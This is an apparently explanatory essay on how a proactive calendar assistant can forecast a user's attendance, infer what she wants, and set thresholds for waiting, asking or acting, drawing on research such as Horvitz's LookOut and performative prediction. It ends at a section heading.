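The best sign that people will carry out an intention is that it stays the same over time, which is a better predictor than how certain they say they are. Intentions based on what a person expects to gain also predict better than those based on social pressure. So if Dana says on Wednesday that she is still coming, that is better evidence than the acceptance she clicked three weeks earlier. If she accepts invitations mainly out of politeness, an assistant should give her acceptances less weight in its forecast.

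Conner and Norman's review suggests that Dana's word is still informative once the assistant knows her record. In 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation between intention and later behaviour fell to 0.22. An assistant that looks only at Dana's absences therefore ignores useful evidence. Past behaviour can also change how well intentions predict what someone will do. Sheeran and Webb report that some experience with a behaviour makes intentions steadier and more reliable. With a great deal of experience, habit takes over and intentions become a poorer guide.

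It isn't clear how well these averages apply to meetings. Much of the research concerns behaviors such as exercise, diet and safer sex, where often nobody else has planned around the person's word. Sheeran and Webb also found that people are more likely to carry out an intention if they feel morally obliged to, or expect to regret failing. Dana has told four colleagues that she will be there, so she may be more likely to keep her promise than a typical person is to keep a resolution to go to the gym, though her recent record suggests that she isn't much more likely.

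### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Forecasts can be right most of the time and still come with misleading probabilities. For example, the confidence formula from 1992 ranks predictions from weaker to stronger, but nothing in it ensures that predictions with a confidence of 0.875 come true 87.5% of the time. Kozierok and Maes planned to show users a chart of past successes and failures at each confidence level before users set the "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds.

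Other systems use the probability in a calculation, so errors in it do more damage. Coordinate estimates the expected cost of interrupting someone who may be in a meeting by weighting the cost if they are there and the cost if they aren't by the probability of each. Suppose a call would cost Dana $10 in the review and $1 elsewhere. If the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that she is in the review, the expected cost is $2.80. If the chance is really 50%, it is $5.50. Bayesphone puts a call through when postponing it would cost more than the expected cost of interrupting. If postponing a call would cost Dana $4, the 20% forecast would make her phone ring when the call should have gone to voicemail.

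To check its calibration, the assistant writes down each forecast before the event, groups forecasts with similar probabilities, and counts how often the event happened in each group. If it gave Dana an 80% chance of skipping each of 50 meetings and she skipped 41, the forecasts look well calibrated. If she skipped 25, the assistant should treat its "80%" as something like 50% in future. A group of only ten meetings would be weak evidence, because anything from six to ten absences would be compatible with a true rate of 80%.

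The same check applies if the assistant is a language model. It can use evidence that an attendance table leaves out, such as an email in which Dana tells a client she will be in Leeds all Thursday. But if it then predicts with 95% confidence that she will miss the review, we still need to check how often its other 95% predictions came true.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. A program that gave every appointment in the Coordinate user's calendar a 64% chance of attendance would be well calibrated over the six months, but it wouldn't help distinguish the meetings the user would attend from those they would miss. The Brier score is a common measure that reflects both calibration and the ability to make such distinctions. To calculate it, you count each event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the forecast probability, square the difference, and average the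 results. Lower scores are better. The program that always gave 64% would score about 0.23. One that gave each of its predictions a 92% probability and was right 92% of the time would score 0.074.

Average scores can hide the errors that matter most when an assistant acts on its forecasts. Suppose two programs are each right 92% of the time, but one always reports 92% confidence and the other 99%. The overconfident program's Brier score is 0.079, hardly worse than the other's. Dana has told her assistant to release her parking space whenever it is at least 95% sure she won't come in. The program that reports 92% never releases the space. The overconfident one releases it every time it predicts that she will stay away, and if its errors are evenly spread, she arrives to find the space gone on about one in twelve of those days. Designers should therefore check most carefully the forecasts near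 the top of the scale, where the assistant will act without asking.

An assistant's own help can make its forecasts look less accurate than they are. The behaviour forecast predicts what Dana will do without help, so if the assistant warns her at 2.45 and she gets to the meeting, it may wrongly record the forecast as a mistake. After a few months, it would conclude that she had become reliable and stop warning her, and she would start missing meetings again. The log should record which meetings the assistant helped with. Even then, the remaining meetings aren't a fair sample, because the assistant will have helped mostly when it expected her to miss the meeting. If Dana agrees, it could occasionally leave out a warning at random before a meeting where her absence would matter little.

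People are also predictable only up to a point. Suppose Dana goes through a list of invitations and says which ones she would like to decline, then does the same two weeks later and gives the same answer for 80% of them. A language model that matches her original answers 72% of the time has done 90% as well as she did. This relative score is a fair way to compare models that imitate her, since a model shouldn't be penalized for failing to match answers she wouldn't repeat, but it is a poor reason to let one act for her. If the model declined invitations based on its predictions, the 28% of answers it got wrong would still be mistakes. Where her answers change from day to day, it would do better to ask her.

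### New users and short records

If Dana missed eight of ten meetings, her true rate of absence could still plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 94%, because ten meetings is a small sample. The assistant has no record for a new user, and mistakes at that stage may do the most harm to the user's trust.

One remedy is to look at a broader set of cases. Horvitz and colleagues did this in Coordinate's predecessor, which predicted when people would return to their desks. It looked for past absences that matched the current one in time of day, day of the week and calendar status. If it found too few, it relaxed these conditions step by step, then tightened them again as more data came in. Several weeks of monitoring were usually enough for informative forecasts.

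Dana's assistant could look beyond Thursday reviews to all reviews, or to every meeting she has accepted. Each step adds cases but makes them less relevant. If the Thursday call at 2 pm makes her miss things, her perfect attendance on Monday mornings is weak evidence about this week. Old cases can mislead in the same way. Maes and Kozierok's agent deleted its oldest examples when its memory filled up, partly to keep pace with changing habits. Tullio and colleagues found that calendar entries from several years earlier used quite different jargon, and planned to stop training on them.

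Another remedy is to combine Dana's record with other people's. Suppose her colleagues miss 30% of the meetings they accept, and the designer gives this average the same weight as ten of her own meetings. That adds three imaginary absences to her eight, out of 20 meetings in all, and gives a forecast of 55%. If she had missed 80 out of 100, the same method would give about 75%, because her own record would outweigh the average. The average should count for more when people are alike, and for little if some colleagues never miss a meeting and others miss most of them. Roles matter too. Tullio and colleagues were preparing separate versions of their network because professors and students can have such different patterns of activity.

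Drawing on other people's preferences normally means collecting their data, which raises the privacy problem again. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by using simulated people. They created 1,000 personas to match census data and had language models play each one through a week of daily activities, reacting to an assistant that offered help unasked. The reactions covered five kinds of preference: when to interrupt, which areas of life to prioritize, how much to do without asking, how to phrase things, and how to adapt to different surroundings.

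Xuan and colleagues trained an assistant on these simulated reactions, then adapted it to individual users with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal signals as it runs without changing its trained weights. This method needs only simple feedback and can run entirely on the user's own device. In simulations it did about as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that retrains the model on people's judgements. In a test with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised responses, and they reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted over several sessions.

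The real participants make this more persuasive than the 1992 test, which had none. But the assistant learned how people like to be helped, and that won't show whether Dana will be at the review. Xuan and colleagues checked that the personas' activities matched statistics on how people spend their time. Personas can pass that check and still react to an interruption differently from the people they represent. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated behaviour depends on the underlying model and on how researchers construct the personas.

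A simulated population is probably good enough for a new assistant's first guesses about manners, such as keeping reminders short or asking before it buys anything expensive, because Dana can easily correct them. To predict her attendance, the assistant would do better to start from her colleagues' average, if they have agreed to share it, and at first to offer only help she can ignore. For example, getting out last quarter's figures before the review wastes very little if she never opens them.

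## Telling what someone will do from what they want

Suppose Dana's assistant now has several months of attendance data and puts the chance that she will skip Thursday's review at 0.9. Suppose too that its forecasts are well calibrated. To work out whether she would want her acceptance withdrawn, it needs two more estimates. If she is going to skip, it puts the chance that she would want this at 0.7. She might be glad to spare four people the wait, but she might also prefer to explain herself, or still hope to make it. If she is going to attend, it puts the chance at 0.05, because people sometimes turn up to meetings they would have been happy to get out of. Weighting each estimate by how likely that case is gives the wish forecast:

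0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635

An assistant that mistook the 0.9 for the chance that Dana wants to withdraw would expect to go against her wishes one time in ten, but would actually do so more than one time in three.

A better attendance forecast would hardly help. Even if the assistant were certain she would skip, the wish forecast would rise only to 0.7, well below the act threshold of 0.95 used earlier. Her reason for missing meetings matters far more. If she misses them because her calls overrun, the 0.7 might fall to 0.1. The wish forecast would then be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095, which is too low even to justify asking her.

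*Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) makes a similar distinction for systems that support people's actions. A forecast of whether someone will accept help leaves their choice open, while a forecast of what happens if they accept takes that choice as given, so the two need separate tests. Dana's attendance log records only whether she came, so it can test the 0.9 but not the 0.7.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

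Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-known technical method for inferring what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a program learns to behave in ways that score well. The inverse method starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

To predict what someone will do from what they want, an assistant needs an assumption about how people get from goals to actions. The usual assumption is that they pick what is best for them, apart from random slips. In a common version, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(α × value), where α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 they choose at random, and when α is very high they almost never slip.

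Dana skipped eight meetings and attended two, so on this assumption e^(α × difference in value) is 8/2, or 4. With α set to 1, skipping is worth about 1.39 units more to her than attending. That conclusion is wrong if her calls overrun against her will, and more data wouldn't correct it. If she had missed 80 meetings out of 100, the method would give the same answer with less uncertainty.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value. Evans and colleagues attributed some mistakes to false beliefs or a bias towards whatever is available soonest, instead of treating them all as random.

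They represent this present bias with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of something *d* days away by 1 + *d*. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/2, or 55, and takes the $100. If the same offers are 30 and 31 days away, they compare 100/31, about 3.23, with 110/32, about 3.44, and plan to wait for the $110. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. Similarly, on Monday Dana might sincerely prefer to attend the review, but at 2.55 on Thursday prefer to stay on her call, and her attendance record shows only the second preference.

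Evans and colleagues inferred preferences from behaviour like this using a simulated walker choosing where to eat. Their program considered many combinations of tastes, beliefs and strengths of bias, calculated how likely each was to produce the observed walk, and favoured those that explained it best. In one test the walker ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a long route to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. A model without present bias infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and attributes the detour to noise. The model with present bias interprets the detour as a way of avoiding temptation, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café.

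When 50 people judged the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so an even split remains possible. Evans and colleagues take this as support for their model, but I put more weight on how close the result is to 50%. Three walks to lunch don't reveal much about anyone's tastes, and a good method should report that uncertainty.

In another experiment, people saw a single walk by someone they knew nothing about. They explained it by mistaken beliefs or plain preference more often than by temptation. Some supposed, for instance, that the walker didn't know a nearer doughnut shop was open. Dana could also be missing reviews because of a mistaken belief, such as that her item is no longer on the agenda. She would then want the assistant to correct her rather than withdraw for her.

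### Why more observation doesn't settle it

Data on Dana's behaviour can't by itself separate her wishes from her biases, however much of it a designer collects. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation couldn't recover the two parts from that knowledge alone.

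The observer can't, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. At least three accounts fit Dana's record:

- She wants to skip reviews and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to attend, and reliably does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She has no preference, and her habits produce the same absences regardless.

All three give identical predictions, so no further meeting could show which is right.

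The second account sounds perverse, but choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By that measure, crude accounts like these three are among the simplest available. Simplicity can't rule out an account with the opposite goals either, since reversing both the goals and the planner adds very little to the program. A sensible account, in which Dana wants to attend but gets absorbed in her calls, needs more detail about when this happens and how strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible accounts are more complex but don't prove it. Their claim seems right to me.

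A designer can get around this result by making normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend has made a mistake, and they often agree with one another. For example, the designer could assume that people who prepare for a meeting usually want to attend it, or that few people like to keep colleagues waiting.

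Asking Dana also requires an assumption, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour. Her answer helps only if what she says usually reflects what she wants. That assumption is modest, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help show what they want. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confidence that he has an even better hand. She would make the same call for either of these opposite goals, but her reasoning would show which one she had. Dana's reasons for missing meetings are useful to her assistant in the same way.

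Other research narrows the possibilities by assuming more about how people decide. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which modelling people's systematic irrationality gave better estimates of their goals than assuming perfect rationality. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where a person's preferences are how they trade one kind of mistake against the other. It finds that more uncertain decisions make these preferences easier to identify, even when the person doesn't decide optimally. For example, Dana's choice about a meeting that might be useful would show much more about how she weighs wasting an hour against missing a decision than her choice about one that is obviously pointless.

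An assistant can also change the situation and see what happens. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that passive observation can't distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one who faces differently scaled rewards, and proposes altering the rewards as a test. Dana's assistant could offer to end her 2 pm call on time. If she agrees and then comes to the review, the overruns were probably why she had missed it. If she is free at three and still stays away, politeness becomes a better explanation for her acceptances. Sometimes the assistant can run this test without intervening, because calls get cancelled anyway.

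### When more use means less benefit

Designers often measure success by how much people use a product. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest who emptied the bowl may have loved the crisps, or may hope the host will put them out of reach.

Their model describes someone scrolling through an online feed as two selves, one impulsive and one thoughtful. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the thoughtful self still has something to gain by continuing. There is also a probability *p* that the impulsive self moves on to the next item regardless. A worthwhile item has an average value *v*, and every item costs *W* in time that the person could have spent elsewhere. The average session then has two parts, one that the thoughtful self wants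 and one that it doesn't:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the thoughtful self stays away altogether. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.89 | 0 | about 9 | about 9 |
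| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Both changes in the middle rows raise a session from five items to about nine, but one nearly doubles the benefit and the other removes most of it. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the two changes. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, sessions get longer until the person quits the platform. The platform in this model has good motives, so the harm comes only from assuming that what the person does is what they want.

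The same thing could happen with an assistant's offers. Suppose a designer compares two times for showing Dana an offer to withdraw from the review, Wednesday morning and 2.58 on Thursday, when she is in the middle of her call. The later offer might well get more acceptances, but the acceptance rate wouldn't show which offer served her better.

Kleinberg and colleagues still want designers to trust some behaviour. A host can safely refill a bowl of salad, and an assistant can probably take Dana's habit of booking the same room as a preference for that room. They also count the thoughtful self's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The assumption usually seems reasonable, but it can fail. If Dana's careful, long-term self agrees to far too many meetings, her impulse to skip some may be the better judgement.

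### Working back from behaviour to wishes

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that designers of machine learning systems often make the mistake of training a system to predict behaviour when they care about a state of mind, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long echoes take to return, and the crew needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances. Similarly, inferring what people want from what they do requires psychology, and collecting more behavioural data doesn't remove that need.

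Software trained on radiologists' diagnoses, for example, learns their errors along with their expertise. Studies suggest that those errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, but according to the paper, no known software of this kind allowed for fatigue. An assistant trained on how Dana answers invitations at six in the evening could have the same fault.

The paper's strongest evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. Newsfeed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race, even after the researchers allowed for how interested users were in the content. Users said they valued posts from friends of their own race and of other races equally. A feature that suggested new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that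 Newsfeed had learned from people's quick reactions rather than their considered preferences.

One remedy is to compare actions that take different amounts of thought. Preparing slides takes Dana more thought than accepting an invitation, which she can do without thinking. If she prepares for a review and then misses it, her absence is probably an accident. If she has never opened an agenda, she may well be accepting invitations out of politeness.

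Another approach is to ask a few direct questions and use the answers to interpret a much larger record. The assistant could go through the eight meetings Dana missed and ask which ones she would have liked it to withdraw from. If she names six, it can estimate the share directly at 75%, which it couldn't do from the attendance log. With only eight answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 93%.

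Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues say they know of no formal techniques that combine psychology and machine learning to solve the whole problem. They think partial solutions are still valuable, and that seems right for an assistant. It can learn that Dana's absences are a poor guide to her wishes and that her choice of room is a good one without having a complete theory of her behavior.

### Combining what users say with what they choose

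PTIME, a calendar assistant built at the research institute SRI International, used both stated and learned preferences. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues designed it for cases where no time suits everyone and the organiser has to give something up (*A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, 2007). One organiser might shorten the meeting, while another might keep its length and move it to a different morning.

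Users began by sorting seven criteria, such as the meeting's timing, its length and who could attend, according to importance. PTIME turned this into 28 numbers, seven for the importance of each criterion and 21 for how each pair of criteria interacted. It then ranked possible schedules, let the user pick one, and used the choice to adjust a second, learned set of numbers. The final score combined the two:

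score = α × stated score + (1 − α) × learned score

Here α is the weight on what the user said, and it can shrink as PTIME gains experience. Suppose a Tuesday slot scores 0.8 on Dana's stated preferences and 0.3 on her learned ones, while a Friday slot scores 0.5 and 0.7. With α at 0.9, Tuesday scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.52. With α at 0.3, Friday scores higher, 0.64 to 0.45.

This formula seems sensible for preferences about meeting times, which people often describe badly, and PTIME's users still chose the slot themselves. Applying it to Dana's rule about keeping Friday mornings free would be a mistake. The rule would lose weight over time even though she had never withdrawn it, and her lapses would count as evidence against it. An assistant that uses this formula should not apply it to such rules.

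When SRI tried PTIME on real users, the users were satisfied and found its suggestions reasonable from the start. There was much weaker evidence that it had learned what they wanted. Their stated preferences correlated only weakly with the researchers' measure of their "true" preferences. The tests with people didn't show that a model built from users' statements beat a random one, or that learning arrived at users' real preferences, although learning did so in artificial tests.

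Berry and colleagues blame this partly on having few users and too little data. An acceptable schedule was also usually among the first three, which left little room for improvement. People may have taken the first acceptable schedule they saw, which would have distorted the learning. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) reports that PTIME typically showed ten schedules and learned by comparing the chosen one with the rest. If Dana picks the second and reads no further, PTIME treats the eight schedules she didn't read as ones she rejected. Search engines had a similar problem because people tend to click on results near the top, and designers improved the rankings by allowing for this.

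Yorke-Smith writes that the wider project concentrated on measuring learning in controlled tests and paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and usable. Some influences on behaviour don't exist in a laboratory, so a system like this also needs testing in real use, which costs more. The PTIME work therefore doesn't establish how well combining stated and learned preferences works. It does show that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant understands them. That matters because Berry and colleagues expected that users who kept finding the first option acceptable might eventually let PTIME make more decisions on its own.

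### Forecasts that make themselves true

An assistant that acts on a forecast can change the behaviour it is trying to predict. Suppose Dana books regular gym sessions and would attend 70% of them if her assistant didn't interfere. She happens to miss three of the first four. Her assistant puts the chance that she will skip the next one at 75% and cancels it to save her a no-show fee. With no booking, she doesn't go, and the assistant records another absence. After ten cancellations, her record shows 13 absences out of 14. The assistant is now more confident that she will skip, even though cancelling the sessions kept it from seeing whether she would have gone.

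A successful warning can make a good forecast look bad, but a cancellation makes a bad forecast look good.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized such effects in 2020 as performative prediction. Standard machine learning assumes that using a model doesn't change the data it will encounter, but in their account the data depend on which model is in use. As *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains, they call a model performatively stable if its predictions fit the outcomes that result from acting on them. Retraining it on those outcomes would leave it unchanged.

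If Dana's assistant cancels a gym session whenever it thinks she is more likely than not to skip it, there are two stable forecasts. If it forecasts a 30% chance that she will skip, it leaves her bookings alone, and she skips 30% of them. If it forecasts 100%, it cancels every session, and she never goes. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second has a score of zero, the best possible. A designer who chose between them on accuracy would pick the one that ended her gym visits.

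*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be well calibrated to outcomes it helped shape, even by a demanding standard, and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is its average loss on those outcomes. So the calibration checks that work for forecasts nobody acts on can't show whether a forecast is safe to act on.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictive model as an intervention, because the prediction helps cause the outcome. When Dana's assistant cancels a session, it should therefore record whether she would have gone as unknown, rather than record an absence. *Human-Oriented World Model* warns more generally that the outcome of the action a system chose isn't enough to show what another action would have led to. The assistant could ask Dana whether she would have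 gone, or it could keep the booking and, the night before, offer to cancel it. The offer may still influence her, but she can turn it down, and her answer is evidence about what she wants.

A forecast of what someone wants can also make itself true. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the resulting purchases that those people like the products. If Dana's assistant keeps withdrawing her from reviews, her colleagues may stop sending her the papers and she may lose track of the project. By spring she may want to be left out, and if the assistant asks her then, she will approve of what it has done. Her answers from before the first withdrawal would be better evidence, so the assistant needs to ask her before it starts.

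## Setting the thresholds for waiting, asking and acting

Dana's assistant estimates a 0.635 probability that she would want her acceptance withdrawn. The same probability would easily justify retrieving last quarter's figures for her, but would be far too low to justify cancelling her holiday. The right thresholds depend on how much an action helps if she wants it, how much harm it does if she doesn't, and how much trouble it is to ask her.

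### Thresholds the user chooses

The simplest method is to let the user set the thresholds. Users of Maes and Kozierok's agents set a "tell-me" threshold for making a suggestion and a "do-it" threshold for acting without approval.

The user set a separate pair of thresholds for each kind of action, and could demand more confidence where a mistake would be harder to reverse. Dana might set the "do-it" threshold at 0.8 for accepting an invitation and 0.95 for declining. With a confidence of 0.875, the agent would accept an invitation for her but only suggest declining one. The agent also kept a list of everything it had done unasked. The user could look through the list at any time and tell the agent not to repeat an action.

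This gives control to the person who has to live with the mistakes, but most people would struggle to choose the numbers. Dana knows that wrongly declining a client's invitation is worse than misfiling a newsletter, but she may not know whether that calls for a threshold of 0.9 or 0.98. A fixed threshold also doesn't change with how busy she is. On a quiet afternoon she might be happy to answer a question that would annoy her during a call.

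### Deriving the thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) shows how to calculate the thresholds from benefits and harms. Its rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value to the user of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood.

If asking is not an option, there are four possible outcomes. The user either wants the action or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or waits. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, *u*, between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, which for Dana is the wish forecast, then:

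value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

On a graph with *p* along the bottom, each equation gives a straight line. The line for acting normally starts lower and ends higher. The two lines cross at a probability that Horvitz calls *p\**, and the assistant should act above it and wait below it. Setting the two equations equal gives:

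p\* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here "harm" is how much worse acting is than waiting when the user doesn't want the action, and "benefit" is how much better acting is when they do. The threshold is 0.5 if harm and benefit are equal, and 0.9 if the harm is nine times the benefit.

Asking adds a third line. A question is usually better than an unwanted action but slightly worse than doing what the user wants, because answering takes time. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting. If it passes above the point where the lines for waiting and acting cross, two thresholds replace *p\**, one between waiting and asking and the other between asking and acting.

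To apply this to Dana, the assistant needs six utilities. The following are invented:

| Option | If she wants to withdraw | If she doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw her acceptance | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Waiting still scores 0.4 if she wants to withdraw, because she can do it herself. A question costs her 0.1 if she wants to withdraw, and 0.15 if she doesn't, since it may annoy her to be asked about a meeting she has already accepted. The three values are then:

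value of withdrawing = p

value of waiting = 1 − 0.6p

value of asking = 0.85 + 0.05p

Asking is better than waiting when 0.65p is more than 0.15, so the ask threshold is about 0.23. Withdrawing is better than asking when 0.95p is more than 0.85, so the act threshold is about 0.89.

At a forecast of 0.635, withdrawing is worth 0.635, waiting 0.619 and asking 0.882, so the assistant should clearly ask. If it couldn't ask, the single threshold for withdrawing would be 1/1.6, or 0.625. Her forecast is just above that, so the assistant would withdraw her acceptance for an advantage of only 0.016, which is far smaller than the likely error in any of the numbers used to calculate it.

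### What moves the thresholds

Changing one or two of Dana's utilities can shift the thresholds a long way:

| Situation | Ask threshold | Act threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| She can easily undo a mistaken withdrawal | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Each question costs 0.1 more | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Suppose Dana's calendar holds every withdrawal for two hours before notifying anyone. If the assistant withdraws by mistake, she can cancel the withdrawal before her colleagues hear about it, so the utility of an unwanted withdrawal rises from 0 to 0.7. The act threshold drops to 0.60, and her 0.635 is now high enough for the assistant to act. But Dana can only cancel a mistake she notices. If she would notice only half the time, the utility falls to 0.35, the act threshold rises to 0.83, and the assistant should ask. A designer who lowers a threshold because an action is reversible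 should therefore check how often people actually reverse it.

When the penalty for asking a question is higher, the assistant asks over a narrower range of forecasts. It now waits at 0.3 and acts at 0.85, where before it would have asked at both. If the penalty were about 0.26 higher than in the first table, asking would never be the best option and the single threshold of 0.625 would return. The penalty for one more question also depends on how many Dana has already been asked that day, which a calculation for a single decision leaves out.

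Horvitz suggests that the threshold for acting should rise when someone is concentrating hard on another task, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and fall when someone is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help does more harm. A bigger screen can also lower the threshold, because an unwanted window is less likely to cover what the person is looking at.

### LookOut

Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or arrange an appointment. Depending on the result, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

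The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that learns to sort messages by their wording. Its initial training set had about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling and half not. LookOut kept learning from its user's actions. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, it stored that message as relevant. This is evidence of behaviour rather than wishes, but people usually open a calendar because they want to.

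LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace these with their own, and the program would calculate new thresholds from them. They could also set the two thresholds directly, as Maes and Kozierok's users did. Another setting made LookOut show a red tick whenever it would have acted, instead of acting. This seems a good way to choose a threshold, because a user can see a week of the assistant's decisions before letting it act on any.

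LookOut's offers of help also had to be well timed. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they turned to the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, though the delay levelled off for very long ones. By default, LookOut based its wait before offering help on this pattern, but it could also learn an individual's timing or use a fixed delay. If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut withdrew it with an apologetic gesture.

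When LookOut couldn't determine what a message called for, it did less. If an email mentioned meeting "later in the week" and LookOut couldn't identify the day, it showed the whole week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz prefers doing a smaller job correctly to guessing at a bigger one that the user may have to undo.

Horvitz explains the rule but does not report how often users welcomed what LookOut did unasked, so the paper doesn't show how well the rule worked. The most LookOut did unasked was open a window and draft an appointment that nobody else could see until the user saved it. The same calculation applies to withdrawing Dana's acceptance, but LookOut's default utilities would be badly wrong for it.

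### More than three options

Assistants now have many more than three options. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's thresholds to any number of them. Each option still has a straight line on the graph, and the best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest there. Some options are never the best at any probability, so the assistant can ignore them.

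Dana's assistant could leave an unsent apology where she will see it. Suppose this draft is worth 0.75 if she wants to withdraw and 0.95 if she doesn't. Leaving the draft is then the best option when the forecast probability that she wants to withdraw is between 0.125 and 0.40, and asking is best between 0.40 and 0.89. The draft replaces the question in the cases where she probably wants to attend, and she can ignore it without answering anyone. At 0.635, asking is still best. If her calls overrun against her will and the forecast is 0.095, the assistant should leave the matter alone.

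Tang and colleagues warn against treating asking, assisting and acting as steps on one scale. A question can bother the user more than a small action, such as putting a private hold on a Friday slot. A designer should therefore work out the value of each option rather than always put questions before actions.

Tang and colleagues point out that asking is worthless, except perhaps as a courtesy, if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer. If Dana's organiser has already cancelled the review, there is no point in asking whether she wants to go.

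Waiting is valuable partly because the assistant can still ask or act later. By Wednesday evening, Dana's 2 pm call may have been cancelled, or she may have written to the organiser herself. If the chance to learn more raises the value of waiting from 0.4 to 0.6 in the case where she wants to withdraw, the threshold for asking rises from 0.23 to 0.33.

### Who sets the utilities

Most users will never enter six utilities, so the designer's defaults will decide most cases. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) used survey experiments to study whether people want an algorithm or a human to make a decision, and found that people tended to keep the default settings. If they treat thresholds the same way, most users will keep the designer's threshold for declining invitations, including users it suits badly.

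Even a user who sets only a threshold is judging how bad one error is compared with another, as Horvitz notes. If Dana sets her act threshold at 0.95, she is treating a wrongful withdrawal as 19 times as bad as a question she would have answered with a yes. At 0.8 the ratio is 4, and at 0.99 it is 99. It may work better to ask her for the ratio than the threshold, with a question such as "How many unnecessary questions would you put up with to prevent one wrong withdrawal?" If her answer is 20, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95.

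Dana's ratio covers only what matters to her, so it counts her four colleagues' time only as far as she cares about it. Yet they bear much of the burden if the assistant wrongly withdraws her, or if it waits and she doesn't turn up. A designer can't fix this by adding up everyone's utilities, because the assistant acts for Dana, but default settings for messages to other people should allow for burdens on them that she won't notice.

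A small error in estimating how much questions bother Dana can shift her act threshold as much as a large error in estimating the harm of a wrongful withdrawal. The threshold of 0.89 assumes that being asked lowers her utility by 0.1 when she wants to withdraw. If the true loss is 0.05, the threshold should be 0.94, and if it is 0.2, the threshold should be 0.81. Changing the utility of a wrongful withdrawal from 0 to −1 raises the threshold only to about 0.95.

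None of these errors would change what the assistant should do at 0.635, because asking has a much higher expected utility than waiting or acting. If asking were impossible, a small error could reverse the decision. For example, raising the value of waiting from 0.4 to 0.45 moves the single threshold from 0.625 to 0.645, so the assistant would wait instead of withdrawing. Before release, a designer can change each utility by a plausible amount and see which decisions flip. When a small change flips a decision, the safer option is usually the better default.

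### When a calculated threshold does worse than a guess

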